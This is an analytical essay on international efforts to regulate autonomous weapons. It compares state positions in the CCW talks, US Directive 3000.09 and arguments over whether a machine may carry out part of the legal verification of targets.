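The landmine treaties offer some evidence for the second of these. CCW members restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. Most governments then decided that fences and time limits were not enough, and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such mines are still in use, partly because some military powers will not give them up before their rivals do. The ICRC considers bans on blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets more successful because states agreed on them before anyone had used the weapons in battle.

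In its working paper, the ICRC also considers the use of these weapons outside war. Police forces might acquire weapons that target people, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Criminals and terrorists might also acquire such weapons.

### Differences among the states that want binding rules

In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. That November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted the statement as a working paper on behalf of a group of states that includes Austria, Mexico and Pakistan but not China. Supporting the statement did not commit a government to the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, which the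 rolling text did not include.

Austria has concentrated on getting negotiations started. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a summary of a panel discussion, describes Austria as leading efforts to reach a binding instrument by 2026. Like Brazil, Austria wanted to keep the deleted paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons, so that the rules would cover more than the use of such weapons.

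Like the ICRC's argument, Brazil's proposal on the moment and circumstances of engagement ties the human decision about a target to a particular time. It would have widened the definition without adding a ban.

Pakistan has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it has pressed for a new treaty for years. It submitted its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) to the expert group and a further paper on the elements of an instrument in 2024. In a 2025 submission on military AI, it argued that humanitarian law relies on human judgement and discretion, which AI systems can hardly replicate, and that delegating the selection and engagement of targets risks violating the law's core principles. It also warned that a system may work well where its developers tested it and fail in a more complicated environment. According to the UN transcript,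 South Korea told the August session that Pakistan had suggested that the definition refer simply to a "specific target" or "targets". Without the word "group", it would be harder to claim that someone who had approved a whole convoy had determined every vehicle in it.

Mexico, which also backed the failed proposal to launch negotiations at the review conference, had co-sponsored a paper on bias in autonomous weapons with Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland and Panama. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A recognition system is biased in this sense if it makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, for example because its training data included few people from those groups.

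China supports a binding treaty in principle, but favours a much narrower ban. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China would prohibit "unacceptable" systems, which operate without meaningful human involvement, and regulate the rest. In October 2025, China said that negotiations should begin "when the conditions are mature", and that states must first agree on a definition and on what the rules would cover.

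The online forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* lists five features from the definition that China proposed in 2018. The weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it is active, it kills regardless of the conditions or targets, and it learns and expands its functions by itself. The Lieber Institute describes these criteria as cumulative, so a weapon would need all five features to meet the definition. An off switch would be enough to take a weapon outside the ban, even if it hunted people. A weapon that kills regardless of its targets is already unlawful, so a ban this narrow would add little.

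China is similarly flexible about the form of human control. According to the UN transcript of the session on 1 September 2026, it was willing to say that the moment of engagement "may also be taken into account depending on operational context". This wording would leave the user to decide whether timing mattered, whereas Brazil wanted to make it a condition.

### "Meaningful human control"

Campaigners often call for "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over what it does, for the use of force to be their own decision. A person who presses a button without knowing what will follow does not have this control. But the phrase leaves open whether people must approve each target, and governments use similar words for quite different requirements. According to the UN transcript, Bangladesh invoked meaningful human control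 on 31 August in support of having people determine each target. The ICRC would let a weapon choose among tanks within strict limits.

In a statement on the rolling text, Human Rights Watch said it cared more about the substance than about the choice between this phrase and the expert group's "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. Under the rolling text, states were to ensure control, but the text did not clearly prohibit weapons that made control impossible. Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias, the loss of human dignity and the legal risks.

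Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for the same ban. The campaign worries that the expert group's focus on compliance with international law plays down the broader importance of human control. This reflects a difference over why human control matters. If it matters only because it helps to prevent unlawful strikes, a weapon that made fewer of them than soldiers do would weaken the case for it. Greater accuracy would not, however, answer the objection that letting a machine select a person to kill is wrong in itself.

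The campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August 2026 and thought one year of negotiations would be enough. It also suggested a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. After the review conference chose a two-year process without a negotiating mandate, the ICRC repeated its call to ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch complained that the agreement did not establish the steps needed to adopt new rules, according to Yeni Şafak.

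### Could strict limits cost civilian lives?

Suppose an army is under fire from mortars at the edge of a town, and the mortar crews move them after every few rounds. The army could shell the places where it thinks the mortars are, or it could send an autonomous munition that recognises mortars and carries a small warhead. The ICRC's limits would rule out the munition because civilians are nearby, but existing law might allow the shelling if the expected civilian harm was not excessive. In that case, a rule meant to protect civilians would lead to more civilian deaths.

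One reply is that the army may have a better alternative than artillery. A drone operator could look for the mortars on camera and guide the same small warhead to each one. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon never excuses an army from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If a different weapon would reduce the harm by letting a person intervene, the law may require the army to use it. Much of the technology that spares civilians, such as precise guidance, also works in weapons whose targets people choose, and the proposed limits do not apply to those weapons.

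The ICRC also argues that earlier bans on weapons aimed at people did not stop governments from developing similar technology for use against objects, such as anti-vehicle mines and lasers that damage equipment. This suggests that the ban on targeting people would leave room for innovation. The argument does not cover the mortar example, where the limit on settings rules out a weapon that targets an object.

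The objection is strongest when the alternatives are unavailable. The enemy may jam the link to the drone, or a threat may arrive too quickly for anyone to respond. Read literally, the limit on settings would keep an automatic gun from shooting down missiles over a town, even to protect the residents. A treaty would need an exception for such defences, and perhaps for other cases where an army can show that the autonomous weapon would do less harm than anything else it has.

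The ban on unpredictable weapons is much less vulnerable to this objection, since nobody can rely on a weapon to spare civilians without knowing what it will do. The ban on targeting people falls in between. Its legal basis would weaken if a weapon could reliably recognise the wounded and the surrendering, and the case for a complete ban would then depend more on the ethical objection to letting a machine select people to kill.

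## The view that existing law is enough and the form of control should stay open

The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Turkey accept that international humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. They see no need for new binding rules, at least for now, and want each state to decide how its forces keep control of a weapon. Some delegations at the expert group's 2019 talks already considered current law sufficient for any challenge these weapons might raise, according to an official summary (United Nations, 2019).

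The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whatever technology an army uses. A rule that fixes the form of human control, such as a time limit or a person's approval of each strike, may not suit every weapon. An hour is a long time for a munition to search a town, but perhaps not for one that searches the open ocean for submarines. The general duty to take feasible precautions can require more in the town without preventing the search at sea. A treaty could also set different limits for different settings, but its negotiators would have to foresee those settings.

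The United States has also argued that states are not ready to negotiate. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that governments still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. The working definition of September 2026 partly addresses the first disagreement. The second remains because governments that think existing law already covers these weapons see no problem for a treaty to fix.

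### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy. It replaced a 2012 version and covers weapons from design to use, whether or not their force is lethal. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not themselves weapons, so software that only suggests targets falls outside it.

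The directive's main rule requires the armed forces to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The United States (2018) told the expert group that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The purpose is to ensure that a weapon does what its commander intends, so that a commander who intends to obey the law can do so.

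The word "judgment" is deliberate. In the same paper, the United States pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the system recommends could control every aspect of the weapon yet exercise little judgement. A commander who studies an area, chooses a suitable weapon and limits its search may exercise a great deal of judgement without approving individual strikes.

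The same preference explains American resistance to the expert group's wording. The Chair's draft for the March 2025 session referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and delegations argued over the words "control" and "judgment", according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*. At an online consultation that May, the United States objected that the phrase was new and did not express an existing legal requirement, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A state may accept the phrase as a description of good practice but still refuse to accept it as law.

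### Tests, and limits of time and area

Since "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, the directive's other requirements give it its practical force. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. A recognition system that finds every tank on a test range may fail once the enemy puts out decoys or covers its tanks with branches. The armed forces must also retest a weapon after changes to check that its critical safety features still work.

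The weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose an officer sends a munition to search five square kilometres for thirty minutes, and strong winds carry it towards the boundary. It can get instructions by radio, but if the enemy has jammed the link, it must end the engagement.

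This resembles the limits that the ICRC proposes, but the directive sets no maximum time or area, so the commander could choose thirty minutes or twelve hours. The safeguard also works only if the weapon can detect that it has left its limits, which an enemy may prevent by sending it false satellite-navigation signals. The directive lists such spoofing among the possible causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the risk.

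The directive requires a weapon to stop or request help when it can't stay within its limits of time and area or within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A commander could make clear identification of the target one of those constraints, but the directive does not specify how clear it must be or require every weapon to request help when a target's identity is uncertain.

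Even a well-tested weapon may hit civilians, and the directive does not require the lowest possible risk. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, because a weapon that never fired would carry no risk. An engagement is unintended if it hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, or causes more harm to bystanders than the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

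A weapon can therefore do exactly what its commander intended and still strike a civilian target. If an officer mistakes a convoy of refugees for a military one, accurate guidance makes the result worse. The directive deals with this separately by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Tests of the weapon can't show whether they have done so.

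### Senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

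Before development, these officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that there are plans for realistic tests, and that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, they must verify that the forces have demonstrated the arrangements for human judgement, that users have adequate training, and that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Each stage also requires a legal review.

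A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, intended targets or operating environment can require a new review. For example, the military could not take a munition approved for attacking warships, give it a target profile for lorries and use it in a city under the old approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review, and neither do some supervised defensive systems that attack objects rather than people, such as a ship's guns for shooting down missiles. These weapons still go through the normal buying and testing procedures.

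### The order to update the directive

The 2023 version was still in force in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) named it as the most recent update. That June, President Trump ordered a new one in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue it and required yearly reviews afterwards. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the expert group adopted its report. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

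The order calls for faster adoption of artificial intelligence, but it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which does not require a person to approve each strike. Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. How the safeguards will work depends largely on the details of the new directive.

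Analysts disagree about how much of the directive needs to change. Just Security, a law and policy website, published an argument for tightening the definitions without overhauling the whole directive. *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover some of the work of identifying targets even when a different machine, or a person, fires the weapon.

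American targeting doctrine may be changing faster than the directive. In April 2026, the military approved a revised version, which it did not publish but Bloomberg News reviewed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That reply describes how the department uses AI now, but the directive would allow a weapon that selects and strikes targets by itself if it passed the required reviews.

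### What the American papers require of target identification

The United States (2019) argued in a working paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, that how the law applies depends on what people use a weapon's autonomous functions to do. It described three kinds of use and later summarised them in a commentary for the expert group (United States, 2020).

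A commander may use autonomy to hit a target they have already chosen, as with a missile that homes in on a selected tank. The tests have to show how often the missile hits something else.

A commander may instead use autonomy to help choose a target. The system might mark twenty vehicles on a screen as probable rocket launchers, and the commander decides which to attack. The commander makes the legal decision, but its quality depends on how much he or she can learn about the vehicles beyond what the system reports.

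In the remaining case, the weapon selects and strikes particular targets that its users did not know about when they activated it. Phalanx works this way when it shoots down a missile that nobody had seen at activation. The users can know what kinds of object the weapon will attack and how it has performed in tests, but they can't examine the particular object. They have to judge beforehand whether the weapon is reliable enough for the place where they will use it.

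The ICRC also puts the crucial judgement before activation, but wants a treaty to restrict the weapon so that people can realistically make that judgement. The United States would let the commander set the restrictions, using test results and knowledge of the area. In its 2019 paper, it said that the regard attackers must show is measured by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. Those standards can develop with the technology, but armed forces largely set them for themselves.

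The directive does not set an error rate above which a weapon may not be used. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The evidence the directive requires is mostly about how the weapon performs in general. For a weapon that finds its own targets, good results suggest that most matches will be correct, but they do not establish that a particular truck is military.

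The United States submitted another paper, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in 2025, when the expert group was arguing over what makes a weapon autonomous. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. The Chair of the expert group used much the same distinction in September 2026 to explain which weapons the expert group's definition excludes.

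The Congressional Research Service (2025) called the group's provisional definition of November 2024 similar to the American one, but the directive's category depends on how people intend a weapon to work, whereas the group's definition depends on what the weapon can do. If a munition can hunt for its own targets but its users intend to send it only after targets they have selected, the directive might treat it as semi-autonomous even if it met the group's definition.

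### The draft articles of 2023

The United States opposes a treaty but has still proposed rules. In 2023, it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom in submitting draft articles to the expert group. Reaching Critical Will lists a 2025 version that Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also sponsored.

*Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* is subtitled "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". Prohibitions based on existing law cover weapons and uses that are already unlawful, and the other measures help states comply. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would go further and cover some uses that existing law may allow. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States referred to the draft articles and maintained that existing law already supplies the prohibitions and rules that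 autonomous weapons need.

Rules of this kind leave the duty to verify a target unchanged, and the people responsible still choose how to meet it. Articles that collected the relevant rules in one place might help armies that have never worked out how to apply them to autonomous weapons. Those responsible would still have to decide whether a particular sensor is good enough to tell a troop carrier from a bus.

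### Would approval of every strike make attacks safer?

Missile defence is the clearest case against requiring a person to approve every strike. Suppose a ship's radar detects eight missiles nine kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, so that they will arrive in thirty seconds. An operator who took four seconds to check and approve each shot would need thirty-two seconds, plus the time to fire the guns, so the ship could be sunk if every shot required approval.

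The approvals might not add much anyway, because the operator would probably be looking at the same radar data as the system, with less time to compare them. People can do more useful work beforehand by deciding when to switch the system on and which part of the sky it may fire into, and finding out whether airliners or friendly aircraft will be passing. During the attack, an operator can watch for signs of a malfunction and stop the system.

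The law does not clearly require more than this. Article 57 calls for feasible measures to verify the target but does not mention human approval of each shot. The ICRC does not ask for approval of every strike either, and the expert group's draft measures did not include it. So the argument works against a strict rule that many treaty supporters are not proposing.

It also depends on features of missile defence that other attacks lack. Missiles move in ways that few civilian objects do, they carry no civilians, and waiting may kill the crew. A munition that searches for military trucks may have many minutes to spare, and an operator looking through its camera might see children in the back of one. Requiring the operator's approval is then feasible and can add information that the target profile leaves out.

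The directive's exemption from senior review reflects some of these differences. A system that defends a ship or base qualifies only if the ship or base has people in it, the system attacks only objects, it responds to an urgent or overwhelming attack, and an operator can intervene before it does unacceptable damage. A separate exemption covers supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where delay may lead to the loss of equipment but not crew. A truck-hunting munition that chooses its own targets would normally need the full review, so under American policy missile defence isn't a precedent for every autonomous weapon.

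### Russia, India, Israel and Turkey

Russia sees no convincing case for any new restrictions, whereas the United States was at least willing to propose draft articles. Russia has long told the expert group that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and needs no adaptation, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Few governments publish enough about their attacks for outsiders to make a case for new restrictions, so states, including Russia, hold most of the necessary evidence.

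India has objected to the timing of a binding instrument and to the choice of forum. It has called such an instrument premature while states lack a common understanding of the weapons, and it voted against the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on the subject because it wanted the work to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. It has taken part in the CCW's work and submitted a working paper in 2025. India's concern about a common understanding has less force than it did in 2023, now that the CCW group has a working definition.

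Israel opposed making the moment of the attack part of the definition because, in its view, what matters is that a person determines the target. It has also argued that autonomy can help armed forces comply with the law by making attacks more precise. Greater precision helps only if the person has determined the right target and that target is still lawful when the munition arrives.

All three, along with the United States, wanted to keep the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. They and several other states pointed out that the word appears in the group's mandate.

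According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its report, that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Turkey wanted the text to remain a framework that records where states agree and leaves them free to pursue legitimate research and industrial activity. In its view, references to human judgement and control do not create a new legal standard.

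Turkey also understood the paragraphs that use the word "must" to reflect obligations that states already have, and to apply to each state only as far as its own obligations go. It noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, and did not want its acceptance of the wording to count as an admission that the paragraphs express settled customary law.

One difficulty with the claim that existing law is enough is that two states can both make it and mean different rules, including on how sure a weapon's users must be before they activate it. Of the five states, only Russia is a party to the Protocol. If the duty to verify targets binds the other four, it does so as customary law, and its exact content is then more open to dispute, as the American reservation on cases of doubt shows.

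### Can each state judge its own weapons?

Under general duties, each state decides whether its own weapons are predictable enough and whether its commanders exercised appropriate judgement. A government under pressure to field a weapon therefore also decides whether the weapon is ready. Human Rights Watch (2019) told the expert group that it had heard the claim that existing law is adequate in debates about other weapons, and that states had often recognised the need for new law anyway. This history shows that new rules can be useful, but whether autonomous weapons need them depends on how well national controls work.

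Defenders of those controls point to legal review and command responsibility. The United States' statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) describes procedures and doctrine that set standards for commanders and operators, who can then be held to account under their own country's law. Legal review is meant to stop an unlawful weapon before it reaches them. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice. An outside body would rarely know as much about a secret weapon as the people who tested it.

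Command responsibility works best when somebody has plainly ignored the rules. An officer who sends a munition into a district that its manual excludes, for example, can face discipline or prosecution. Command responsibility is less effective when everyone follows the procedures and the weapon still misidentifies a civilian bus as a troop carrier. A pilot who makes a reasonable mistake may also escape punishment, but a fault in a recognition model can repeat the same mistake in every munition that uses the model. The review before fielding is therefore important for finding such faults.

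The American system shows some signs of strain. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of the ten posts it was authorised to fill in 2023.

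The GAO survey was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo that does not have the force of a directive. The survey does not show that an autonomous weapon passed senior review with these problems. But the directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy, and the reviewers under the directive need expert staff to check that they are.

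The workload is also likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans a new command for autonomous warfare, which should begin operating by October 2027. In September 2026, the defence secretary ordered lawyers to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a familiar gun that shoots at drones, but it would be short for a weapon whose lawfulness depends on how a new recognition model performs among civilians.

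National policy is also easier to change than a treaty. The Pentagon can waive the senior review, and a president can order a new directive within three months. Supporters see this as a strength because a rule written for older technology may no longer make sense. But people living where the weapon searches, and governments deciding whether to match a rival's restraint, cannot rely on today's safeguards lasting.

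States would still judge their own compliance with a treaty, because others could not inspect their weapons, but the treaty could narrow what they had to judge. If it limited searches to one hour, a government that let its munition search for twelve would have broken the limit, however small its officers thought the risk was. Under the general rules of existing law, the same government could argue, perhaps correctly, that twelve hours was reasonable in the circumstances.

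## The view that a machine may carry out part of the verification

The ICRC and the United States disagree about a treaty, but both put the decisive human judgement before activation. Sari argues that nobody can complete the judgement that early. If a weapon chooses its own target, the last part of verification has to happen after launch, and he thinks the law allows the weapon to do it. He published a short version of the argument with the Lieber Institute on 25 August 2026, six days before the expert group's final session opened.

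### The four parts of verification

Sari finds four parts in verification, which Article 57 treats as a single act. Analysts examining a possible mobile rocket launcher, for example, first gather information about the object and the situation around it. The ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol mentions land and air reconnaissance, by people or by technical means.

The analysts then assess how reliable the information is. A photograph may be a week old, or the enemy may have put out a decoy. The US military's law-of-war manual lists a review of accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions.

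Next, they decide whether the object, such as a rocket launcher, is legally a military objective and whether any rule protects it from attack. This is the only part that Article 57 expressly mentions.

Finally, the attackers confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they have characterised. Sari calls this "individuation". In his Lieber Institute article, he points out that attackers can know that rocket launchers may be military objectives without knowing whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

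In NATO's process, positive identification confirms the particular object, sometimes weeks after a board has approved the target based on its file. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues until somebody or something has made that confirmation.

If a person has chosen the target, people can complete all four parts before launch. If the weapon will choose the target, people can still decide which category of object is lawful to attack, build the target profile and set the threshold for a match. But they can't confirm the particular object before launch, because the weapon hasn't found it yet.

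### Does the duty apply to a particular object?

The argument depends on the premise that attackers must verify the specific object they attack, not only its category. Article 57 requires them to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean particular people and things. Another article of the Protocol supports this reading, since it forbids attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective".

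The drafting history also supports the view that attackers must verify the particular object, not just its category. The ICRC's draft rules of 1958 required that a target belong to a category of recognised military importance and also that attackers "duly" identify it. The second requirement would have added nothing if the category were enough. Negotiators dropped the phrase "duly identified" from the final article when they replaced an absolute duty with a duty to do everything feasible. They objected to how strict the duty was, not to its focus on particular objects.

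Sari also relies on two criminal appeals that arose from the war in Bosnia. Dragomir Milošević, a general who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this in 2009. They held that the distinction between civilian and military must be made case by case, and looked at the status of the people targeted in specific incidents. In the 2019 appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the judges asked whether an attacker with the same information and in the same circumstances could reasonably have believed that the object attacked was contributing effectively to military action.

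The Milošević judgment counts against an officer who declares a whole district military and lets a weapon strike whatever it finds there. But the judges in both cases were reviewing past attacks, and did not have to decide when verification must be complete or whether a belief about an object nobody had yet seen could be reasonable.

The Karadžić test even leaves some room for the ICRC's position, because it concerns the beliefs of the person contemplating the attack. A naval officer may have good reason to believe, before any ship appears, that anything transmitting a certain military radar signal in a certain stretch of sea will be an enemy warship. The treaty and the judgments require attackers to have grounds for believing that each object they attack is a lawful target, but do not clearly require those grounds to come from examining each object.

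### Who does what with Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari applies the four parts to two Israeli weapons, Harpy and SPICE-250. The Harpy example follows the weapon's normal use. In normal use of SPICE-250, a person selects the type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon, so Sari instead imagines a similar weapon searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. The manufacturer has said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether SPICE-250 may strike something else if it can't find its assigned target.

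| Part of verification | Harpy | A weapon modelled on SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People assemble a library of hostile radar signals. The weapon listens for signals in its area. | People build profiles of the two target types. The weapon searches the area with its camera. |
| Assessing reliability | People set how certain a match must be. The weapon compares each signal with the library. | People set how certain a match must be. The weapon compares each object with features it has learned. |
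| Characterising the target in law | Before launch, people decide that active hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. | Before launch, people decide that both types of target are military objectives. |
| Confirming the particular object | The weapon determines that one emitter is a hostile radar and dives on it. | The weapon classifies an object, ranks it against others, tracks it and confirms the match before striking. |

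Harpy carries out a fairly modest part of the verification. It recognises a radar by its hostile signal, the same feature people used to define the target category. It strikes as soon as it has confirmed the match, so the identification has little time to become outdated. Its signal library still has to be correct, however. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, warns that radar-homing missiles may hit civilian radar stations.

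The second weapon does more of the verification. It relies on an object's appearance, so its confirmation is only as reliable as the link between appearance and military status. Because time passes between detection and strike, it must also keep track of the same vehicle, even if a similar one drives past. If it finds several targets, it must choose among them. Article 57 requires attackers who can choose between objectives of similar military value to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A weapon that ranked targets only by military value could select a different one.

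Sari sees a further difficulty if such a weapon could change its own profiles or thresholds as it learned, because it would then be altering the legal characterisation that people had made, not just applying it.

Both examples involve objects that are military by nature, which makes the division of work between people and machine look clearer than it often would be. If soldiers might be using a house, people can't fully determine before launch whether it is a military objective, because that depends on what is happening there when the weapon arrives. A weapon that searched for such houses would have to carry out part of this legal assessment as well.

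### Three options after activation

Sari argues that if people can't finish verifying the target before launch, they can't finish judging proportionality either, because the expected harm to civilians depends on where the target is and what is around it. He describes three ways for those responsible to meet their obligations after activation.

A weapon can return the decision to a person, along with enough of its sensor data for that person to assess the attack. This slows the attack, and Sari calls it "operationally self-defeating" in his Lieber Institute article. It also requires a communications link, which the enemy may jam.

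They can delegate the remaining assessments to the weapon, but current technology can't assess proportionality. Sari reports near-universal agreement that today's AI systems can't make the contextual and value judgements that the rule requires. For example, a system might use a camera to count the people near a radar, but it can't judge how many of their deaths destroying the radar would justify.

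The weapon can instead be programmed to disengage whenever an attack might harm civilians or civilian objects. This option requires the least from the technology, since the weapon never has to weigh lives against military advantage, but the weapon will often have to abandon its attack. The proportionality rule also protects civilian property, so a car parked beside a radar could be enough to stop the attack. An enemy who knew this could protect the radar by parking cars around it.

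Disengaging also works only if the weapon can detect what it is supposed to avoid. A receiver that picks up radar signals can't detect a family living next to the radar. If the weapon has no other sensor, its users have to choose a place where there are no civilians, which is one of the limits the ICRC proposes.

Sari goes too far when he says that the proportionality rule applies only after the weapon has selected a target. The rule forbids commanders from deciding to launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. If a commander knows that most of the enemy's radars stand on the roofs of apartment blocks, she can expect civilian deaths before the weapon has selected a radar. The assessment therefore has to begin before launch, even if nobody can complete it until later. Sari does insist that the rule binds people throughout, but his account of its timing gives no clear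 test for the decision to launch.

### Lawyers for and against delegation

Sari accepts that the duty to verify falls on people, but he doesn't think Article 57 requires them to do all the work themselves. Among the lawyers he cites in support, William Boothby calls the provision "agnostic" about whether a person or something else takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli holds that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, as long as they set the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them.

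Sari adds that the French text of Article 57, unlike the English and Spanish texts, uses wording that is not confined to natural persons. This is weak evidence, because the wording could refer to an institution such as a military staff and does not show that the negotiators considered a machine that verifies targets.

He limits armies' freedom to delegate. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. He would allow a machine to perform all four parts only if it could reach the required level of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely harm to civilians. States disagree about that level. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty".

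The Protocol also requires that anyone whose status is in doubt be presumed a civilian. Damian Copeland argues that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" refer to human thinking, so a state may require people to perform or directly control the functions that those rules govern. Sari replies that a weapon applies the presumption when it holds fire because a match falls below the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the fault lies in the setting, not in a machine's having applied it.

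Other writers reject delegation more firmly. Sari reports that Dustin Lewis would reserve the application of international law "solely to humans". Sadjad Soltanzadeh argues that delegating respect for legal norms to a machine is logically impossible, so more capable machines would not change his view. Richard Moyes shares Sari's premise about specific objects but draws the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that a person must apply legal judgement to an attack on the specific military objective at the time of that attack.

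Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti consider autonomous weapons unlawful because machines can't exercise the discretion that the law requires. Sari thinks the ICRC's reasoning leads to the same result, because if only people may make legal determinations, and one of those determinations can't be made until the weapon is acting alone, then no autonomous weapon can be used lawfully. The ICRC does not accept this conclusion, and its call for a treaty to regulate these weapons would be odd if they were all already illegal.

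In his Lieber Institute article, Sari also points to a tension within the ICRC's position. The ICRC endorses a study by the International Law Association, which found that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". Somebody or something must therefore keep checking the target after activation, and Sari says that in a weapon which selects its own targets, the machine must do this. That is true if nobody is watching the weapon, but a person with a separate drone overhead could also keep checking, and the ICRC wants such supervision wherever it is feasible.

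### Assessment "by a human"

Both sides can cite paragraph 12A of the June 2026 rolling text in their support. It calls for a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", and refers in particular to the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets.

Sari sees two readings. Under the first, a person must be answerable for the legal assessment but may leave parts of it to the weapon. An officer who had studied the area and approved Harpy's signal library and threshold could meet this requirement. Under the second, only people may assess legal obligations, so the officer would have to judge before launch that every radar Harpy might strike was lawful to attack.

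Sari thinks only the first reading is tenable, because he believes the second would make every autonomous weapon unlawful and so defeat the purpose of the text. The neighbouring paragraph gives him some support, since it explains that human judgement and control do not imply constant direct control. Supporters of the second reading can point to the plain meaning of "by a human".

The mention of "effects" suggests a position between the two. The clause assumes that the weapon identifies and selects targets, and calls for a person to assess the consequences. The officer would have to work out what the weapon was likely to strike and whether the law allowed it. She wouldn't have to examine each radar, but accepting blame afterwards wouldn't be enough.

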